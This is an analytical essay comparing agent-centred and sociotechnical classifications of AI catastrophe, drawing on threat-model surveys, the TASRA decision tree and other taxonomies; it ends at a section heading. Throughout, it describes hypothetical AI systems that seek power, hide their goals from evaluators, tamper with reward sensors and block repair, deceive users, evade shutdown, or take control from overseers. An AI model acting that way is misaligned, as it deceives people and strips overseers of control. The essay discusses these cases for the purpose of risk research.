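# Agent-centred and sociotechnical ways of classifying AI catastrophe

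## What are the two framings, and what do they disagree about?

A classification of AI catastrophes lists the ways AI could do harm on a very large scale and gives a rule for sorting cases among them. Writers on AI risk use two broad kinds of rule. An agent-centred classification sorts catastrophes by what an AI system was trying to do and how it came to have that goal. A sociotechnical classification sorts them by the arrangement of people, institutions, incentives and machines that produced them. The same event can appear under completely different headings in the two classifications.

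*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. It finds that researchers, policymakers and companies often use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, which makes a coordinated response harder.

A list can also be complete but useless. *TASRA*, a taxonomy by two computer scientists at UC Berkeley (Critch and Russell, 2023), gives the example of a scheme that sorts catastrophes only by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Every catastrophe would fit into one of the two categories, but nobody would learn anything from it. Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions, so its value depends on who will use it and for what.

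### Who uses a classification

Researchers use a classification of AI catastrophe to choose problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has separate headings for assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems and for assessing their downstream impact. Someone working under the first heading will probably study how models behave, and someone working under the second will study what happens around them.

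Governments use classifications to assign duties. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires AI providers always to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, which the code leaves them to identify.

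AI laboratories write safety policies around legal categories. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines. Auditors, journalists and citizens can use such categories too, although *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes earlier harm taxonomies as designed mainly for policymakers.

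### The basic terms

An agent is a system, human or artificial, whose behaviour is well explained by its goals and choices, though the field has no agreed definition. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, note that some broad formal definitions include thermostats and even soap bubbles. The condition "well explained" excludes a thermostat, because a description of its switch predicts everything we could predict by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees. A system that plans a week of purchases, revises the plan when prices change and tries a second supplier when the first refuses counts as an agent, because its goal is the simplest explanation of what it will do next.

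A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of something other than what its principal or developer wants. Some writers use the word more broadly, for any AI behaviour with harmful results. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that this makes misalignment a catch-all explanation for failure that no evidence could refute. Harm and misalignment can also occur separately, since an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. He therefore asks that misalignment be judged against a goal someone set for the system before the outcome was known. The two framings can disagree only if the word is used in the narrow sense, because in the broad sense every AI catastrophe is misalignment by definition.

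An institution is an organisation or a lasting set of rules that shapes how people act, such as a company, a regulator or a market. An incentive is whatever makes one choice more rewarding than another for the party choosing.

"Catastrophe" refers to the scale of the harm and leaves its cause open. Where the threshold lies varies enormously. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, reserve the word for harm that reaches roughly 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people, and still allows an eventual recovery. They reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential. California sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025),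 then adds a condition that has nothing to do with scale. A frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
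- evaded the control of its developer or user.

So a definition that opens with numbers ends with a judgement about what kinds of event count.

### Three questions behind the categories

A classification can sort catastrophes by what caused the harm, who is accountable for it, or where someone could have stopped it.

One of Slattery and colleagues' two schemes classifies harms by cause. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Agent-centred classifications mostly fit this scheme, and they treat the AI system's goal as the cause that matters.

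Critch and Russell based their taxonomy on accountability. Their decision tree classifies risks by whose actions led to them, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately, but not by the AI system's goals. Accountability can be hard to assign even in a small incident. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses a case in which an AI agent carried out a request from someone who was not its owner, and lists four parties that might be at fault: the person who made the request, the agent, the developers of the software framework who gave it unrestricted access to a computer's command line, and the company that trained the underlying model.

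*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which applies criminology to recent incidents with AI agents, divides responsibility for preventing the next incident among developers, evaluation partners, operators and platforms. It treats this responsibility as separate from blame and legal liability. A platform that did nothing wrong may still be the easiest place to put a barrier. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches the barrier to the type of incident, recommending automatic cut-offs, like circuit breakers, for accidental losses of control and escalating countermeasures when a system is deliberately working against its operators.

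Many schemes do not separate the questions of what causes a catastrophe, who is at fault and where best to intervene. Grey and Segerie, for example, say that they sort risks by "causal responsibility" in order to find points of intervention. This is convenient in a textbook, and it works whenever the three questions have the same answer, but often they do not.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports an experiment in which ordinary people judged causation and blame differently. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI system together caused bank accounts to be hacked, then rated each from 0 to 100 for causing the loss and for blame. When the user had ordered the hacking and the AI system had carried it out, the AI system received 62 for causation and 47 for blame, while the user received 82 and 87. Participants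 were also asked how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution, and their answers for the two did not differ significantly. They blamed the user far more than the AI system, although they apparently thought that removing either one would have helped about equally.

The ratings reversed when the user asked only for money and the AI system chose hacking as the means. Participants then rated the AI system at 80 for causation and 74 for blame, compared with 51 and 50 for the user. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's causal share but did not change the AI system's. The case was fictional, and roughly fifty online participants judged it in each condition. Carro and Lagnado present the results as a description of common sense and make no claim about how liability should work. The results suggest that people's sense of who caused a harm depends heavily on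 who chose the means and on which parties the story mentions, and people who design a classification choose in advance which parties to mention.

### A blackout, sorted twice

Suppose a company that supplies electricity to homes in one region has an AI system buy its power and tells it to keep costs down. Prices are usually lowest just before delivery, so the system buys most of its power then. Three competing companies use the same product, and their copies do the same. Power plants get few advance orders, so they keep less capacity ready. On a very cold evening, all four systems try to buy at once, and there is too little power for sale. The region loses power for two days, and sixty people die.

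Classifying the case by the system's goal requires knowing what the utility wanted. If its managers wanted power that was both cheap and reliable, the system followed the wording of its instruction but defeated the purpose, a type of misalignment that engineers call specification gaming. If the managers understood the danger and preferred the savings, the system did what they wanted and the case is not misalignment. A third version, in which the system hid the shortfall from the managers so that they would not switch it off, would be the most alarming on an agent-centred list. The blackout is the same in all three versions, so only evidence from before it, such as the wording of the instruction, the managers' messages and the system's planning records, can distinguish them.

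Sorted by the people and organisations involved, the case looks like this:

| Party | What it did | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sold one product to four utilities after testing it with a single buyer | A test with several copies buying in one market |
| Utility | Rewarded savings and kept no human check on late buying | A minimum reserve that the system could not trade away |
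| Competitors | Bought late as well, which turned one thin margin into a regional shortage | A joint agreement to buy part of their power early |
| Regulator | Checked the utilities' supply plans once a year | A daily check on how much power each had secured |

Nothing in the table depends on what the AI system was trying to do. The daily check would probably have caught the shortfall in all three versions of the story. But repairing the first utility's system would have left three others buying late, and the utility that paid more for early power would have lost customers to them. Human traders under the same pressure might well have started buying late too. Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a pattern like this, which continues no matter which agents carry out its steps.

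Two analysts can classify the blackout differently and still agree on the facts, because one is explaining the system's behaviour and the other is allocating duties. Both can accept that the system misread its instruction, that the utility owes its customers an answer, and that a daily check was the easiest remedy.

The choice of heading still has consequences. The blackout's sixty deaths exceed the threshold in California's SB 53, but the risk would not count as catastrophic under that law, even if a frontier model bought the electricity, because buying electricity late is not one of the three things the statute lists. Grey and Segerie, whose threshold is far higher, count a regional power outage as a local risk. Whether the blackout counts as "loss of control" also depends on the definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts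 a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system circumvents or opposes human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust. The first two versions of the blackout fit only the passive kind, and the paper reviews only the active kind.

### The dispute

Once the three questions are separated, the remaining dispute is whether a list of AI catastrophes should be organised around the misaligned agent, include it as one category among several, or not use it as a category at all.

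Critch and Russell observed in 2023 that most research papers on societal-scale and existential risk had focused on the misalignment of a single advanced system, which makes misalignment the organising category in practice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds a strong version of this view. In a 2026 statement quoted by Großmann, it calls for a halt to AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem. A classification based on this view still includes competition and weak regulation, but as reasons why a misaligned agent gets built or goes unnoticed.

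General surveys tend to list misalignment as one category among several. Grey and Segerie set it beside misuse and systemic risk. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the sustainable-development institute IISD, places possible loss of control under malfunctions, next to malicious use and systemic risks. Another scheme has four categories: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which reviews several of these schemes, finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". Separate categories can be useful, though, because merging misalignment and misuse would hide a trade-off between them. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned general-purpose agents and aligned ones in the wrong hands both threaten catastrophe, and that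 many current techniques against misalignment plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

The case for having no such category is partly about language. Lemieux and Abouzeid call misalignment "the developer's word" because it keeps attention inside the developer's boundary and away from the registries and platforms that also failed. They replace it with "deviance", an agent's departure from a rule that some audience holds, so their analysis still begins with the agent's conduct. Critch and Russell go further, since someone can use their tree to classify a catastrophe without knowing the AI system's goals.

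## How do classifications built around a misaligned agent work?

To place a catastrophe in an agent-centred classification, an analyst has to work out how an AI system acquired a goal nobody wanted it to have, and how that goal led to harm. In schemes that treat misalignment as one category among several, the analyst has to do this only for cases in that category.

The clearest scheme built entirely on the agent comes from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). In November 2022, eight of its researchers published the post "Clarifying AI X-risk" and an accompanying survey, "Threat Model Literature Review". One of the eight, Victoria Krakovna, who posts as Vika, collected both with other posts from the team in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022).

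A threat model in this sense is a story of how AI could lead to catastrophe. *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides by Shah, another of the eight, divides such a story into a development model, which explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. Shah thought researchers needed both and did not yet have compelling examples of either. The group wanted a better account of the risk so that it could choose research projects, and this purpose shaped its categories.

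### How the system gets the wrong goal

The DeepMind group allowed for two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. The first version of the blackout is an example of specification gaming, which Google DeepMind (2020) compared to a student copying someone else's homework and getting the right answers without learning the material. By then the laboratory had collected around 60 examples from AI systems. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns an undesired goal even though the designers specified the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a separate kind of failure.

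Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot to carry boxes to a red door, which is also the nearest door in every training run. They then move the robot to a building where the nearest door is blue. If it carries the boxes quickly and safely to the blue door, it is still competent but has learned a different goal from the one they intended. The DeepMind group would call this goal misgeneralisation, but would not use the term if the robot drove into a wall, because it would no longer be competent.

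The group identified specification gaming by looking at the feedback a system received in training. They defined good feedback as feedback that rewards exactly the outputs a competent and well-motivated AI would choose, and they classed a case as specification gaming if any of the feedback was bad. They acknowledged that this is awkward, because one bad reward among a huge number is enough, even if it made no difference to what the system learned. A reader objected that no real feedback could meet the standard, because a system can always fake what its overseers observe. One of the group replied that he did not expect perfect feedback in every possible situation, and pointed to research that tries to make the reward reflect all the information the system itself has.

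Good feedback can still leave a system's goal undetermined. Google DeepMind (2022) described two possible systems that behave identically in training. One does what its designers intend, while the other pursues a different goal but hides it to avoid being penalised. A specification that rewards only intended behaviour could therefore produce either system, and an analyst with only the training record could not tell which one had caused a later catastrophe.

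### How the goal leads to catastrophe

The scheme's second axis is the path from the goal to the catastrophe, which also has two values. One is misaligned power-seeking, in which a system with an unintended goal acquires power because power helps it achieve that goal. The other is the interaction of multiple systems. Any realistic future includes several AI systems, so their presence alone does not put a catastrophe in this category. The group reserved it for harm that comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and cannot easily stop or replace.

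A surveyed paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues shows how the two axes combine. It describes an agent that is rewarded for keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it can observe only through a sensor. The agent can experiment to find out whether its reward depends on the room's actual temperature or on the sensor's reading. Once it learns that the reward depends on the reading, it can tamper with the sensor, and it then has a reason to stop people from repairing the sensor. The DeepMind reviewers thought the paper argued the last step, from tampering to catastrophe, too briefly. Cohen answered that an agent guarding its reward can always use a little more energy and that people need some of that energy to survive.

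The survey covers ten threat models, which fall into the scheme as follows:

| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming only | Both causes | Goal misgeneralisation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Interaction of multiple systems | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The group concluded that alignment researchers agree more than their arguments suggest. Half of the threat models combine both causes with power-seeking, as does the group's own consensus model. The researchers asked which story would be most likely if misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and left open how likely such a catastrophe is. They found Ajeya Cotra's story closest to their own. In it, a company trains a single model on many tasks with human feedback. The model works out that it is in training and what its evaluators want, and it behaves well because good behaviour scores well. Later the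 company runs many copies to automate research, and the copies find that they can do better by taking control from the people who oversee them.

Although the agreement is real, it also shows that the first axis separates these stories poorly. The group noted that the five threat models in the middle column would still lead to catastrophe if either cause were absent. Preventing the catastrophe Cotra describes would therefore require addressing both causes.

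The bottom row has far fewer entries. It contains Critch's story of a robust agent-agnostic process and a story by Paul Christiano in which AI systems become ever better at meeting easily measured targets while people lose the ability to correct the targets. The researchers had not analysed this row much, and they said other technical causes could also lead to its outcomes. They marked its two empty cells as possible gaps in the literature. A scheme that requires a technical cause fits Critch's story badly, since he holds that the outcome depends little on how any particular agent works.

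One reader of the post doubted that power-seeking belonged at the centre. He argued that training on human ratings already rewards answers that mislead the raters, and that companies will hand much of the economy to AI because it is profitable. Systems that mislead people profitably will then spread, whether or not any of them plans to. He thought this account should be more probable than one that depends on power-seeking, because it needs fewer assumptions.

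One of the researchers, speaking only for himself, guessed that catastrophes involving explicit deception are perhaps 20 times as likely as misalignment catastrophes without it. He also argued that the extra detail is useful in practice, because if a system knows that its designers would object to what it is doing, researchers can look for ways to get that knowledge out of it. This argument is stronger than his guess about the odds, but it supports the scheme as a guide to laboratory research. A regulator choosing where to act would need a different argument.

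### Schemes in which the agent is one box

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) covers more than misalignment. It sorts catastrophes into a grid by the AI's level of power and the kind of agency behind the catastrophe, and includes only those that result in human extinction or the end of civilisation. The level of power gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare, because Turchin and Denkenberger expected AI to grow more powerful over time. They used the kind of agency to determine whether prevention should be aimed at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

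A few cells give an idea of the range:

| Agency behind the catastrophe | Example | Level of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Accident in critical infrastructure | Present-day narrow AI |
| Human terror | Swarms of small killer drones | Robots with some language and other skills |
| People taking a risk for gain | Early adoption of untested AI | Robots with some language and other skills |
| Non-aligned AI | A system that turns everything into paperclips | AI that has taken over the Earth |
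| Several agents | An economy that grows without humans | Robots with some language and other skills |
| No agency | A super-addictive drug | Robots with some language and other skills |

The grid treats AI agency as something that develops. Turchin and Denkenberger regard a flaw in an early system's goals as its programmers' mistake, and count the system as an agent in its own right only once it models itself and has final goals. Even then, if the system acts rationally on a goal that does not match human values, they hold responsible either AI safety researchers or the organisation that built it without doing enough safety research.

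They also recognised that several agents can each behave rationally and still produce an outcome that is bad for all of them, as in an arms race. They wrote that regulating one agent will not prevent this, so the remedy has to reach all of society. This is close to a sociotechnical position, but they also advised concentrating prevention on the "main contributor" to an accident, and their own example shows how hard it can be to identify one. They listed a crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars under human error because the safety driver was not watching the road, but to prevent such crashes they recommended improving the car's ability to recognise pedestrians.

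Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, reduced the columns to four and dropped the levels of power. They sort risks by proximate cause, meaning the cause closest to the harm:

- Malicious use is an intentional cause. Someone uses AI to do harm, for example by making a pathogen.
- An AI race is an environmental or structural cause. Competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems, although this is in nobody's interest.
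- Organisational risks are accidental causes, such as a leaked model or a laboratory that ignores internal warnings.
- Rogue AIs are an internal cause. The system optimises a flawed objective, its goals drift, it seeks power or it deceives its overseers.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the four causes from an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, which Turchin and Denkenberger describe as a coarser version of their own grid. Only the last cause depends on the AI system's goal. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it the most technical of the four, and they propose research on honesty, transparency and hidden functions in models, along with rules against the riskiest uses. For an AI race, they recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

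These categories are difficult to apply because one catastrophe can involve several of them. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. The proximate cause is malicious use, but the race came first and the leak could have been prevented. In another example, they describe how competition and a weak safety culture lead to the release of a system that nobody can control. If this case were classified under rogue AIs, it would look like a technical failure. Classifying by proximate cause gives each case a clear heading but hides the earlier causes.

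Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) classify loss of control as a malfunction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that governments can draw on, with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They group it with ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and define it as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas.

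Bengio and colleagues define loss of control by the situation, without specifying the system's goal. A system could meet the definition by pursuing power, or by continuing to run after everyone who knew how to stop it had left. The heading "malfunctions", rather than the definition, suggests a fault inside the machine. They classify a slower loss of human control separately, under risks to human autonomy, where they report a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of AI assistance. Some researchers fear that this kind of decline could weaken people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues consider it highly speculative that such losses could add up to a wider social effect.

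### Can anyone name an AI system's goal?

All these schemes work only if at least some AI systems have goals stable enough to name. How stable the goals must be depends on the category. A system that exploits a loophole in a test needs a goal that lasts as long as the test, while one that behaves well for months and then takes control needs a goal that survives changes of task, user and setting.

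Gardner and Baulin found that some formal definitions of an agent include soap bubbles. If a soap bubble has a goal under a definition, then showing that a language model has one under the same definition tells us very little. After a catastrophe, an analyst can always describe a goal that would have produced it.

Goals may also change. A system that keeps learning could come to value a means for its own sake, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to a person who first wants money for what it buys and later wants the money itself. When many systems interact, they may copy one another, or competition may favour those with particular goals, and the group could develop goals that nobody gave to any one system. Hendrycks and colleagues see such changes as a route to rogue AI. The changes are also a problem for the classification, because the goal that developers named at release may no longer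 be the system's goal when the harm occurs, and a goal that belongs to a whole population of systems cannot be attributed to any one of them.

The best reply is that saying a system has a goal makes a testable prediction about its behaviour. Engineers can write down the goal they think a system has, put the system in a situation where another goal would lead to different behaviour, and see what it does. The warehouse robot fails such a test at the blue door. Engineers can run the test without deciding whether the robot really wants anything, whereas with a soap bubble there is nothing to test.

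Recent evidence supports this reply for short tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of 2025 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also report that models more often found loopholes in evaluations, which is easy to predict if we assume that a model is trying to score well. They found that models also distinguished tests from real use more often. This last finding matters most for power-seeking, because a system that hides its goal has to know when someone is watching, although a model can also recognise a test without hiding anything.

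In the discussion under the 2022 post, the reader who preferred the simpler story thought that training could produce systems that mislead people out of habit, much as people often deceive themselves first and others afterwards. Someone who inspected such a system's reasoning might find no plan to deceive. The researcher who answered him cared less about whether the deception was explicit than about whether analysis of the system could reveal it, which he thought was a reasonable hope. Another commenter, who endorsed the whole categorisation, was unsure whether language models would become goal-directed enough for the deceptive part of the story. Specification gaming is well supported by observed behaviour, but this evidence does not establish the kind of lasting goal that the power-seeking row, which holds eight of the ten threat models, depends on.

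### When no AI system has a bad goal

The blackout is such a case if the utility's managers understood the danger and preferred the savings. The DeepMind group would probably leave it out, because they limited their survey to threat models in which the main source of risk is technical and set aside those that depend on poor human decisions about how to use AI. But their definitions don't clearly exclude it. They call a system misaligned if its goal differs from what its designers intended, and this system's goal matched that intention, assuming its designers wanted what the managers wanted. However, they call feedback bad if it rewards something a well-motivated AI would not choose, and a well-motivated AI might well have refused to risk a region's power supply. If so, the blackout counts as specification gaming. The classification depends on whether "well-motivated" means loyal to the utility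 or concerned for the people it serves.

An analyst using the four causes listed by Hendrycks and colleagues could classify the blackout as an organisational accident, since the utility kept no human check on late buying. That category suggests sensible remedies, such as audits and a better safety culture, but they all apply within one company. The analyst could instead classify it under the AI race, which would also cover the other three utilities. Turchin and Denkenberger have a column for several agents that fits the case reasonably well, though their advice to look for a main contributor would not help much when four companies all did the same thing.

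Classifications built around a misaligned agent use a residual category for catastrophes that don't fit elsewhere. Turchin and Denkenberger's column for no agency includes both an AI that gives harmful advice by mistake and a catastrophe that happens because nobody built an AI to prevent it. These cases share only the absence of an agent, so grouping them doesn't help identify a common remedy. Grey and Segerie list race dynamics, accidents, indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability separately from their three main categories. They put the "Production Web", Critch's story of companies that automate until nobody can steer them, in an appendix of scenarios. Google DeepMind added structural risks to its list in 2025 but directed its technical work at misuse and misalignment.

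The systemic category of Bengio and colleagues looks more promising. They define systemic risks as those resulting from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Four utilities running the same product would be a small example. But under this category, their chapter on risks covers only the labour market and human autonomy. They discuss competitive pressure and unclear legal liability in a later chapter, as obstacles to managing risk. A regulator who read only the chapter on risks would therefore miss the competition that led all four utilities to buy late.

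## How does an accountability-based classification sort risks?

Critch and Russell start their classification with cases like the blackout, in which several parties contribute to one harm. Their decision tree has five yes/no questions about whoever created an AI technology.

The tree covers any harm that AI technology causes on the scale of a whole society. Critch and Russell include harm to individuals once it is widespread enough, so their threshold is much lower than Grey and Segerie's. Some of their examples involve unemployment or social anxiety but no deaths, although they think several of the same types of harm could also reach the scale of human extinction.

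### Five questions about the creators

The analyst takes the questions in order and stops at the first "no":

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. "Bigger than expected" |
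| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. "Worse than expected" |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Were they primarily state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

If all five answers are "yes", the case belongs to type 6, state weaponization.

Diffusion of responsibility covers harm for which no single institution is primarily accountable. Critch and Russell illustrate it with the story "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism". Scientists develop an algorithm that predicts things about people from public information, and employers use it to turn away applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of these applicants cannot find work and steal to get by, while the police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so the predicted arrests take place. The type also includes the Production Web and the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", in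 which trading algorithms from many companies interacted.

In such a case, perhaps no company can see the whole pattern, so Critch and Russell want regulators who can. They compare algorithms to food. Nobody notices a trace of lead in one meal, but many such meals can damage a population's mental health, which is why the United States has an agency that tests and tracks food. They suggest that companies report their use of computing power as they already do for money and controlled substances. Eventually, one or more institutions would monitor how algorithms interact around the world. Critch and Russell leave open whether the public, governments, an international organisation or a professional body should see the results.

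A "bigger than expected" harm can come from a single team. In one story, a chatbot that advises people about stress does well in a six-month trial, and a free version then spreads to more than half of people in their twenties. It often tells them to get some distance from the source of their stress. Whole groups of friends receive this advice at once, and many leave their jobs or colleges together.

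The trial did not reveal the problem because it had not recruited groups of friends, much as the developer in the blackout example had tested its product with only one buyer. Critch and Russell recommend "scope sensitivity", which means a system should behave differently, usually more cautiously, when many copies of it are running. A chatbot can send one person to Central Park for a pleasant lunchtime walk, but a million copies doing the same would overcrowd the park. Each copy would need at least a rough idea of how many others exist. With that information, the four electricity buyers could have bought more of their power early.

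The third type covers technology that its creators expected to improve society. In Critch and Russell's story, a company with over a billion users releases a tool that drafts replies to emails and privately explains the reason for each draft. Users accept more drafts when the explanation makes them nervous about offending someone, so the tool learns to make them nervous. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes secretive and easily offended.

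Research on alignment appears under this type. Critch and Russell describe how a system serving a single user might learn to trick the user into thinking it is helpful, create new problems so that the user needs it more, or prevent the user from switching it off. One remedy they propose is to make the system uncertain about what the user wants, so that it has to find out from the user's behaviour. Such a system has less reason to deceive the user, because deception would make that behaviour a less reliable guide to what the user wants. They warn that this remedy can still fail if the designers describe the problem wrongly, and that it does not deal with technology that changes what people want. The classification therefore treats misalignment, which much of the literature uses as its organising category, as one group of problems within one of six types.

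Willful indifference means that the creators foresee harm as a side effect of something else they want, such as profit, and allow it. In the paper's story for this type, a company's automated testing system finds that the company gains users when existing users cause one another problems that only its product can solve. Some employees object, and one arranges an outside audit. The auditors, unable to understand the system, find no fault, and the company carries on. Critch and Russell recommend AI systems that auditors can understand, along with laws and professional standards that require companies to be continually examined.

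Critch and Russell tell no stories about weaponization because they think it is easy enough to imagine a criminal loading a delivery drone with explosives. Measures that stop criminals from modifying AI systems would also hinder states without strong AI laboratories of their own. For more capable states, Critch and Russell propose research on AI mediators that could help countries agree on treaties or share control of powerful systems, though they admit this may be a long shot.

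### Why the tree leaves nothing out

Critch and Russell borrowed the structure from fault tree analysis, a method safety engineers have used since at least the early 1960s. Engineers start with the accident they want to avoid and divide the ways it could happen by asking whether particular conditions hold. Suppose a fire alarm stays silent during a fire. The engineers first ask whether it had power. If it did, they ask whether the sensor detected smoke. If the sensor did, the fault must lie somewhere between the sensor and the bell. These cases cover every way the alarm could have failed, even if the engineers don't know which one occurred.

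The same reasoning applies to the decision tree. Each answer leads either to a type or to the next question, and both answers to the last question lead to a type. Any harm that meets the starting condition therefore falls into exactly one of the six types.

Any yes/no question provides this guarantee, even the one about prime numbers that Critch and Russell dismissed as useless. Their own questions are better because the answers affect what people should do. A company needs better trials if it did not foresee how far its product would spread, but outside pressure if it foresaw the harm and accepted it.

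The guarantee also depends on every question having an answer. The second to fifth questions are about what "the creators" expected, what they intended and whom they worked for. If ten companies built the interacting parts of a harmful system for ten different purposes, "the creators" did not expect or intend any one thing. Critch and Russell therefore ask first whether there was a unified group of creators. They describe type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types don't cover everything.

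So type 1 is also a residual category, like Turchin and Denkenberger's column for catastrophes with no agency. It is more useful than that column because its cases share a problem that suggests a remedy. When nobody is accountable for a process, a government can make someone accountable or set up an institution to monitor it.

But the type is also very broad, because the analyst stops at the first "no" and never asks what the many contributors knew. Four utilities whose managers all understood the danger of buying late would be classified with four whose managers had no idea. The first four would probably need a binding rule, since each would lose money by acting alone. A warning might be enough to start the others looking for a solution.

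### An earlier scheme with one creator in mind

Critch and Russell compared their tree with an older classification that has no such first question. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asked how an AI system comes to be dangerous. He classified the possible answers by cause and by whether the system became dangerous before or after deployment, which gave him eight paths:

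| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A military builds a robot soldier | Designers give a system goals that conflict with human values | Astronomers extract an AI from an alien signal | A system improves itself and begins to pursue its own goals |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses a system's objective, so that it tries to cause cancer instead of curing it | A system misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept a system friendly | A system pretends to be harmless for years and then takes over |

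The first three columns cover external causes and the last covers internal ones. Yampolskiy argued that deliberate malevolent design was the most important problem, because someone who sets out to build a dangerous system can include every other kind of flaw in it. Critch and Russell also include deliberate harm, but only at the end of their tree, after four types of risk that don't require anyone to want harm.

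Critch and Russell called the older scheme useful but not exhaustive, because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. This criticism is only partly fair. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) reads the scheme as an attempt to cover every path to a dangerous system, however unlikely. The environment column is for miscellaneous outside causes, so it is hard to think of a cause that would fit nowhere. Yampolskiy also noticed that a group of collaborating AI systems may be dangerous even if each one is safe. He put this possibility in the bottom right-hand cell and discussed it in the same paragraph as AI systems that develop addictions or delusions.

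A stronger objection is that each entry in the scheme describes how a particular system went wrong. In "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", the algorithm works as designed throughout, predicting arrests that then happen. An analyst using Yampolskiy's scheme could classify this as a mistake made before deployment, but would then be placing the fault in the algorithm, when most of the harm came from employers and police using it at the same time.

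### A developer that warns and builds anyway

Suppose a company says publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but builds such a system anyway, spending half its budget on safety and intending no harm. If the catastrophe happens, the first three answers are "yes" and the fourth is "no", so the case counts as willful indifference. None of the questions is about precautions, so the company falls into the same category as the one in Critch and Russell's story, which ignored its own employees.

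Such a company is easy to imagine. Critch and Russell begin their paper with a statement, signed a few weeks earlier by leading AI scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An executive who signed it could say that the danger comes from other companies' systems. The third answer would then be "no", and a catastrophe caused by the executive's own company would be "worse than expected".

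The classification could also discourage companies from looking for danger. A company that studies its system carefully and publishes alarming results has shown that it expected a substantial risk, while one that never investigates can honestly say it expected none and receives the milder label. This would matter a great deal if a government penalized companies according to the six types. Critch and Russell attach remedies to the types instead, and those for willful indifference, such as outside audits of systems that auditors can understand, would suit the careful company reasonably well.

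A sixth question, whether the creators took reasonable precautions, could separate the careful company from the careless one. People would disagree about the answer, because they disagree about whether any precaution could justify building something that might kill everyone. Those who think no precaution could justify it would say that "willful indifference" describes both companies accurately. Others believe that a careful developer makes the world safer by building the system before a careless one does, and would find the label absurd. The tree cannot settle this dispute, but its wording favours the first view.

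The third question is also difficult because expectations come in degrees and change over time. If an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster and the chief executive thinks there is none, the analyst has to decide whose opinion counts as the company's and whether 5% is "substantial". The analyst also has to choose a date. In the story about the testing system, the harm would have counted as "worse than expected" on the day the system first learned its trick, but as willful indifference once the employees had explained the problem to management and management had done nothing.

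### The same superintelligence under several headings

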